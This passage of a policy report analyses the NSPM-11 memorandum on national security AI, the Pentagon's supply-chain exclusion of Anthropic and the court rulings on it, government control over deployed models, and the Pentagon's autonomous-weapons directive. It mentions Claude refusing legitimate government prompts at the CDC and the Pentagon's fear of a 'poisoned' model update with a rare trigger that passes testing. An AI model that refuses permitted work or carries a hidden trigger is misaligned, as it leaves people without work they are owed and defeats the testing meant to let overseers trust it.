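NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" but does not define that phrase. The phrase must include the framework, which implemented NSM-25. It is less clear whether the phrase also includes the guidance that each department wrote for its own staff, as NSM-25 had ordered. NSPM-11 tells agencies to update "all relevant policies" after the new governance policy appears, which suggests that at least some existing rules continue until then.

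Guidance with a legal basis separate from NSM-25 is more likely to survive its rescission. The Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* states that it supports DoD Instruction 8510.01, the Pentagon's standing rules for managing risks to its computer systems. Rescinding NSM-25 would not by itself cancel the instruction or the guide. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also remained in effect pending its update.

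A president cannot repeal statutes by memorandum, and several still apply:

- A 2007 statute requires certain agencies to have privacy and civil liberties officers who report to Congress. Those officers no longer have to describe AI waivers, because that duty came from the framework.
- The defence authorisation act for 2023 gives some responsibilities to chief AI officers, as the framework acknowledged. M-25-21 separately requires agencies to have such officers.
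- The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the Pentagon, ODNI and other agency heads responsible for securing their national security systems. NSPM-11 uses the same division of responsibility for its contract provisions.
- Laws on surveillance, privacy and discrimination apply to AI as they do to other tools.

The framework expressly required agencies to comply with international humanitarian and human rights law, and it directed the military to follow a 2023 political declaration on responsible military AI. NSPM-11 refers only to "applicable laws". Treaties still bind the United States, but the declaration was not a treaty, and the framework's instruction to follow it no longer applies.

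The most significant gap came immediately after signing. M-25-21's minimum practices do not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system, and the framework's practices ended on 5 June. The White House therefore had no published minimum practices for high-impact AI in those systems until officials issued the new governance policy, which was due by 3 September.

### More cautious or less

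Reviewers disagree about whether NSPM-11 is more or less cautious than earlier policy. Klare sees it and EO 14409 as a turn towards a "more cautious, custodial stance", whereas Small Wars Journal describes a shift from "cautious governance first" to speed first. Much of the disagreement comes from their points of comparison. Klare compares the memorandum with Trump's 2025 policies, which treated AI as a race with China and promised to remove regulatory barriers, while Small Wars Journal compares it with NSM-25.

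On agencies' use of AI, the Small Wars Journal argument is more convincing than Klare's. Klare presents the testing requirement as a departure from earlier guidance, but NSM-25's framework had required more detailed tests, and OMB had required testing of high-impact civilian AI since April 2025. Many of the restraints he identifies apply to suppliers, and a government can be very cautious about depending on a company while placing few limits on how it uses that company's product.

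The White House blames NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" but has not identified them. Some of the framework's language fits the description, since it told chief AI officers to promote equity and inclusion in AI governance and to pursue "equitable outcomes". Trump could have removed those lines and kept the requirements on testing, training and human oversight. The stronger argument for a full replacement is that the framework asked agencies to complete about a dozen practices before using high-impact AI, which could slow adoption. But the White House has published no evidence of how much the practices delayed it.

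Although ARI generally favours enforceable AI rules, it welcomed the memorandum. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, who praised the attention to technical talent, secure computing, testing and updated guidance on autonomous weapons. These measures mostly improve the government's ability to use and assess AI. The statement does not discuss the loss of the listed prohibitions, which is EPIC's main concern. The two positions are compatible because an agency with better engineers and a test range can still use AI for something the framework would have forbidden.

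Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technology, sees "more continuity than change" between NSM-25 and NSPM-11, and points to their shared emphasis on a human chain of command. Both memoranda also seek faster purchasing, shared systems, staff training and secure computing. They differ on safeguards, as NSM-25 made named officials accountable and listed what they had to do, while NSPM-11 keeps the accountability but leaves others to write the list.

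Horowitz doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out a policy of responsible AI, given its broad view of presidential power. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum clearly bans censorship and unlawful surveillance but creates no dedicated body or reporting duty to enforce the bans, so a commander who breaks the rules is accountable to superiors who may have wanted the result.

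Nguyen is more positive. He describes the memorandum as a model of "assured intelligence", in which a government that depends on private AI companies uses contracts and its own tests to check whether it can trust their products. He still argues that Congress should write the main elements into defence and intelligence legislation, including the weapons rules, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and funding for independent evaluation. A statute would outlast a change of president, and Congress could define unlawful surveillance, which NSPM-11 leaves to existing law and the executive branch's interpretation of it.

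## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and government control of deployed models

Three months before Trump signed NSPM-11, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from its supply chain because the company would not let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. NSPM-11 addresses the questions the dispute raised. Section 2(c) covers who can control a model after the government has deployed it, and section 3(b) covers what happens to suppliers that act against the government's policy.

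### The limits Anthropic wanted to keep

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

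Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and let the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address".

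Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under such a term, the only limits on use are the law and the Pentagon's own rules, which it can rewrite. The term therefore could not address Amodei's concern that the law itself had gaps on surveillance.

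### From ultimatum to exclusion

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to military systems and as essential to them, a contradiction that Lin later counted against the government.

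Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that the technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump posted on Truth Social an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its own accounts. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed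 the ban on commercial activity.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum completed on 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. In it, Michael argued that Anthropic's terms gave the company an "operational veto", that it could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that it had become hostile in the press. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an active operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

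Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two purchasing statutes that use similar names for the risk but define it differently. Congress requires challenges under the newer one to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

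| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
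| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | No set procedure, but constitutional due process applies | Before the decision, or afterwards in urgent cases |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked the section 3252 designation and stopped agencies from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's orders. The Pentagon remained free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial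 harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during an active conflict.

In her final ruling, Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts such as hacking and does not cover openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it. Hegseth's letters to Congress omitted the discussion of less intrusive measures that the statute required. On the constitutional claims, Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and denied it a hearing before acting.

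Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. She also ruled for several agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because Anthropic had not shown that those agencies had made a final decision to stop using its products.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as intended. The majority saw no retaliation because, in its view, the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not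 on the company's views about regulating AI. It also held that prompt notice and a later chance to respond satisfied due process.

The different statutory wording explains only part of the disagreement, since both courts also considered the same constitutional objections. The courts also weighed the evidence about refusals differently. Lin discussed a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which Claude refused some prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident is weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in military use, though it shows that training can block legitimate government work.

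Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. The statute's phrase "any person" is plainly wider than "an adversary", so the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic was an enemy. But "otherwise manipulate" follows a list of hostile acts such as sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. A restriction that a developer discloses to its customer does not fit easily into that list. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, had said at the May hearing that she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

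### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would take the case. His evidence is limited to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

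The section 4713 exclusion remains in effect, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors and subcontractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies from Trump's order, although any of them can still stop using Claude for ordinary purchasing reasons.

The rules for contractors' own use of Claude are less clear. In the California case, the Justice Department said that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, lists these statements. But the statements were about the section 3252 designation, which Lin has since struck down, and do not settle how far the surviving exclusion reaches.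 *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggests that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

### Other agencies and other developers

Most agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on USAi, its AI platform for agencies, on the day of his post, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The State Department, the Treasury and Homeland Security also cut off Claude or began to do so.

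Some agencies were working with Anthropic again within weeks. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Lin cites news reports that NASA and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos and that OMB was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. The NSA's use did not necessarily break the Pentagon's instructions, because the 180-day removal period had not ended, but adopting a new Anthropic model is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company might sabotage its products.

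Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other Pentagon vendors had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. Amodei runs a competing company, and the court record does not contain OpenAI's contract. In May, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight developers, all signed after Hegseth had ordered that all AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. The developers probably accepted that language, but a company could do so and still train its model to refuse certain requests or keep its own staff involved in deployment.

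### Section 2(c) and the power to prevent use

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

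The sentence is unclear about whether government approval excuses all three or only modification. An agency might want the developer to have a remote switch in case a model starts attacking other networks. Under the first reading, the agency could agree to the switch in advance, but under the second it would have to refuse the switch or control it itself.

A written usage policy is probably not a "capability" to prevent use. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was a promise by the customer, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see whether users followed it. A vendor would also struggle to get a court to halt a forbidden use. In a copyright suit against the government, for example, federal law would limit the vendor to monetary compensation. The policy could still deter a careful official from a forbidden use, but so could any contract term.

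The administration may take a broader view. Michael treated Anthropic's restrictions as a veto, and Crowell & Moring reads NSPM-11 as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. But the memorandum does not contain the phrase "any lawful use", a demand that comes from the January strategy, which covers only the Pentagon. An intelligence agency outside the Pentagon could accept a short list of excluded uses without clearly violating section 2(c).

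A limit with exceptions on request is harder for commanders to plan around than a fixed one. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to exceed a limit. Commanders can plan to use another tool when a use is always excluded, but they cannot know in advance whether the company will grant an exception. An exception process meant to make the policy more flexible can therefore make it look more like a veto.

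Refusals trained into the model differ from both because they can stop a task without anyone at the company acting. Section 2(c) does not mention them. The better reading is that an agency accepts these refusals as part of the product if it tests a model, learns what it refuses and deploys it anyway. The developer has no continuing power over that copy. This reading depends on good testing, however, and no test can cover every request a user might make in a crisis.

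### Hosting and updates

A contract can forbid a vendor from switching off a model, but it cannot remove the vendor's ability to do so. Because section 2(c) refers to capability, where the model runs matters more than the contract's terms.

| Arrangement | Who outside government could interfere | Fit with section 2(c) |
|---|---|---|
| The agency sends requests to the developer's own servers | The developer, at any time | Poor, even with a contractual promise |
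| A cloud company runs the model for the agency, and the developer has no access | The cloud company | Good as regards the developer; the cloud company needs separate controls |
| The agency runs a closed model on its own computers under a lasting licence | Nobody directly, though the agency may depend on the developer for support | Good |
| The agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers | Nobody directly | Good, but nobody may be obliged to fix faults |

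Claude Gov largely met this standard before NSPM-11. According to evidence the government did not rebut, once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" the deployed copy. If the administration wanted to prevent a remote shutdown, Anthropic's arrangement was a reasonable one to copy. The government was still exposed to the cloud companies, which section 2(c) also covers as commercial entities.

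Even an agency with its own copy of a model needs a licence that does not expire during a mission and a way to keep working if the developer declines to sell the next version. Section 2(c) protects systems already in use but does not oblige any company to supply new ones.

Safety updates would have to follow the same path as new models. Lin explains that Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the replacement before approving it, which already satisfies the requirement for government knowledge and approval. An agency could also keep the old version available in case the new one performed worse.

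This restriction delays fixes. If a developer discovers that a certain phrase makes its model reveal secrets, it can fix its public service without permission, but for the agency's version it can only warn the agency and offer a replacement. The agency then has to choose between a known flaw and a model it has not finished testing. A sensible contract would set a deadline for the warning, provide for a shorter emergency test and let the agency restrict the model in the meantime. It should also define a "material" modification, which NSPM-11 does not. New weights would surely count, and so should a new filter that blocks a type of request, but a change to the screen layout should not.

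By the end of the California case, the government's main argument was about updates to Claude. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, but the Pentagon later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that it feared a "poisoned" new version. Approval alone cannot remove that risk, because a model could pass every test and still behave badly when it encounters a rare trigger. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the same concern applies to every supplier that replaced Anthropic.

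### Section 3(b) and a "pattern of conduct"

Section 3(b) requires agency heads, "to the maximum extent permissible by law", to end contracts "for default or for convenience" with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. Each head acts with respect to particular systems, such as Pentagon systems whose compromise would be debilitating, so the provision does not clearly cover an offending company's unrelated contracts.

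The test is vague. A pattern normally requires more than one act, and "repeatedly" suggests even more, but the memorandum sets no number of acts or time period and gives the company no right to respond. It is also unclear how a company can act inconsistently with section 2, most of which instructs agencies. An unapproved change to a deployed model would be a fairly clear case. Refusing to sign a new term is less clear, because a company that declines to sell on certain conditions gains no power over a system the government already uses.

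A pattern of conduct alone cannot justify termination for default, because the government has to prove that the contractor failed to perform the contract. If it proves this, the contractor may have to pay the extra cost of buying a replacement. If it does not, the standard clauses usually convert the termination into one for convenience, and the government has to pay for work done and reasonable closing costs.

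Three hypothetical vendors show the difference. The first vendor's contract includes its usage policy, which it refuses to remove. It is performing as agreed, so the agency can end the contract only for convenience. The second has signed a clause based on section 2(c) and twice changes its model without approval, which could justify termination for default. The third keeps to its contract but criticises the Pentagon in newspapers. Its statements are not a default, and ending the contract because of them, even for convenience, could violate the First Amendment, which the Supreme Court has applied to government contractors as well as employees.

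If the offending company is a subcontractor, the agency has no direct contract with it, so the agency has to make the main contractor replace the subcontractor or end the main contract. A contractor that could lose a large project because of one AI supplier would probably drop the supplier long before the agency proved a pattern, so the threat could have a broader effect in practice than the legal power itself.

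The memorandum lists testing, sharing threat intelligence and other mission-critical uses, with extra oversight, as examples of work that could justify a one-year waiver. The NSA's reported use of Mythos would fit these examples well. The memorandum does not specify whether an agency can renew a waiver. A vendor under a waiver would have little reason to invest in long-term support.

Section 3(b) ends existing contracts but, unlike the supply-chain statutes, does not bar a company from bidding for new ones. The statutes also require officials to find that less intrusive measures are unavailable, while section 3(b) does not. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic under section 4713, so the exclusion would remain in force if a later president withdrew NSPM-11.

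### The vendor's consent and the government's needs

The government argues that military missions cannot depend on a vendor's consent. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operational decisions that belong to elected leaders and the commanders they appoint. The argument is strong against case-by-case approval by a vendor. A company's executives do not answer to voters and usually lack the classified information behind an operation, and a commander who has planned around a model cannot easily replace it overnight. The argument is weaker against limits that both sides agreed to in advance, because the government can plan for those or buy elsewhere.

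A developer can use a limit to warn customers about what its product cannot do. Amodei based his objection to lethal autonomous warfare on Claude's reliability, and a developer usually knows more than its customer about how its model fails. That objection would no longer apply if tests showed that a model was reliable enough, which could one day happen. His objection to mass surveillance is partly a judgement about what the law should forbid. The government can fairly reply that Congress should make that judgement, but until Congress does, an "any lawful use" term lets the agency that wants to conduct the surveillance decide.

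Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the ruling may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Complaining privately to Congress has also become harder because, according to Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors on 20 November 2026 to report congressional requests about their work with the executive branch and to withhold communications that officials consider privileged.

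Trade groups expect the measures to discourage suppliers. The App Association (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon's action could make small businesses less willing to bring new technology to the government. CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Both groups represent potential sellers, so they have an interest in narrower powers. But their concern is relevant to the aims of NSPM-11, which calls for "diverse suppliers" and blames earlier administrations for depending on single vendors. Whenever a developer leaves the market or the government removes it, the Pentagon becomes more dependent on those that remain.

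## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous warfare was one of the two uses that Anthropic would not permit. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which applies regardless of the limits a supplier sets. If a supplier accepts an "any lawful use" term, the directive is one of the main written limits on putting its AI into a weapon.

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued the directive in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks reissued it in January 2023. NSPM-11 required another update by 3 September 2026. No public sign of a revised directive had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

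### What counts as autonomous

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator can watch and stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not.

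The directive's definitions depend on what the operator does, not on how advanced the weapon is. Israel's Harpy drone, which could already find and destroy enemy radars in the early 1990s, arguably counts as autonomous, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A modern missile that locks on to its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its users follow tactics that make it likely to find only the targets they chose.

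A weapon's classification also depends on its intended use. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly complete a whole mission alone, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision to attack. Under the directive, officials can treat such a drone as semi-autonomous if nobody intends to use it in an autonomous mode. Commanders cannot later switch to autonomous attacks without the approval the directive requires for such attacks.

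### No ban and no "human in the loop" rule

The directive neither bans fully autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every strike, although many people believe it does one or the other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, "contrary to a number of news reports", American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters at the time that the directive did not prohibit "any particular weapon system".

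CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in the 2012 version, and it does not appear in the 2023 version either. Yet *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the news site NOTUS, reports that in June 2026 a defence official cited the directive when telling the site that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not support this claim, because it sets out a procedure for approving weapons that choose targets without an operator.

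The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service calls it a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the setting. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon, without controlling it afterwards. This flexibility is useful for a ship facing dozens of incoming missiles, when approving each shot would take too long. But it gives officials little basis for rejecting a design because it involves people too little.

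### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, or software that is not part of a weapon system. It binds only the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

Four kinds of weapon fall under the directive but do not need approval from senior officials:

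- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if they target equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again if they target equipment;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was too broad, since almost any attack by a drone in enemy territory could count as self-defence. He also pointed out that enemy tanks usually have people inside. The wording supports his concern, because it does not limit the exemption to sudden or mass attacks. The main restraint is that operators must be able to stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable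 damage.

### The two senior reviews

Any other autonomous weapon needs approval twice, each time from three officials.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
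| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Failure and tampering | The design minimises the risks | Protections and monitoring are in place |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that staff can reprogram it quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

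As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of the three officials who decide whether development can begin. Early laboratory work and field experiments do not need senior approval.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier act requires annual reports to the defence committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

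The public learns much less. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. By 2023 the Pentagon would not comment on reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Just Security infers from the directive that the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. But the directive only requires approval or a waiver for such a weapon, and its text does not show whether officials have granted either.

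### An example: a drone that chooses its targets

Suppose a company develops a drone to hunt mobile missile launchers. A commander marks a square 20 kilometres across, sets a two-hour limit and launches the drone. It searches the square for launchers and attacks any it identifies, without further human input.

The commander has chosen an area and a type of target, but no specific target group, so the drone is autonomous. No exemption applies, because the drone uses lethal force to attack, not to defend a base or vehicle. With an abort button, the drone would be operator-supervised but would still need both reviews, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence.

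Before development, the reviewers must verify that the design keeps attacks within the square and the two hours. If jamming blocked satellite navigation and the backup system drifted by 2 per cent of the distance flown, the drone could be 400 metres off course after 20 kilometres. It would then have to keep its attacks at least 400 metres inside the boundary. If it could not tell whether it was still in the square, it would have to break off or get an operator's input. Jamming might block the radio too, so the drone would need to be able to break off by itself. The reviewers also consider the risk to anything that is not a target, such as a civilian lorry that looks like a launcher.

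Before the military fields the drone, the reviewers need test results as well as plans. Realistic trials would include decoys, jamming and lorries that resemble targets, and the operators would have to show that they understood the drone's limits. The directive requires the military to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" but sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewers have to judge what is acceptable.

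Approval covers only uses of the drone broadly similar to those the officials reviewed. If the drone was approved for attacking launchers in open desert, using it in a city or against soldiers would probably require two new reviews. If an operator instead selected every vehicle before the drone attacked it, the drone would be semi-autonomous. It would then need no senior approval, but the military would still have to test it.

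### What the manufacturer has to provide

The directive binds Pentagon staff, so a manufacturer's duties come from its contract. The directive contains no checklist for suppliers, but the military would struggle to meet the directive's requirements without evidence from the company that built the weapon.

The manufacturer would normally have to supply working hardware and software for trials against an enemy that adapts its tactics, including cyberattacks. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and, if the weapon uses AI, confirm that staff can rapidly reprogram it using new data. That could be difficult to demonstrate if the company keeps sole control of retraining.

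The documents would need to explain how the weapon selects targets, what its controls do, how operators activate and deactivate it, and how it resists tampering. The Department of Defense also requires "appropriate" technologies and data sources that relevant staff can audit and explain. The word "appropriate" leaves room to negotiate, but a developer that refuses to describe its training data could keep the weapon's manufacturer from meeting the requirement.

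After the weapon enters service, testers must still check that each software change has not weakened critical safety features. They also monitor the weapon's operating states, such as searching, tracking and attacking, and how it moves between them. If an update let the hypothetical drone go from searching to attacking without first tracking the target, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation could order new tests of the whole system. The manufacturer would therefore need to keep detailed records of every version. Replacing the AI model inside a weapon could require particularly extensive retesting, because a new model may behave differently in many situations at once.

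### The 2026 update

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that NSPM-11 ordered annual reviews of the directive after the September update "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". Before NSPM-11, the Pentagon only had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Under the memorandum, autonomous weapons should also respect the chain of command and operational authorities, according to Small Wars Journal. The 2023 text already makes commanders responsible for using weapons within the terms of their approval, so this instruction alone may not change much.

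Congress should know about any unpublished revision to the directive, because the defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed NSPM-11. In his letter, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that allies might respond by restricting American bases or flights, which would give adversaries a reason to trick hastily fielded weapons into causing such incidents. He asked six questions:

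1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including from targets recommended by AI?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents to undermine American access to allied territory?
3. How is it balancing rapid adoption against the risk of enemy manipulation?
4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
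6. Who is responsible for reducing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's drone organisation, have staff for this?

Gallego requested answers by 26 June. He had received none when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter, and no reply had become public by early December. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

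Just Security proposes tightening the directive's definitions rather than rewriting it completely. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. The formation is a specific target group, so the attack appears to be semi-autonomous. But the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may search for them one by one. The example is a strong case for a more precise definition, because the answer could determine whether the swarm needed senior approval.

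CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap for software that could order attacks by itself, but it would not cover software that only recommends targets to a person, which Gallego also asked about. In the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. Reviewing the weapon would do little to prevent such an error.

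### The 2027 defence bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the annual defence authorisation bill by 18 votes to 9 in June 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Its autonomous weapons provisions would turn parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that they would:

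- require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force;
- require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control if systems fail;
- require records of the data and logic behind target selection;
- put the existing review process into statute and add testing criteria;
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
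- prohibit the use of AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

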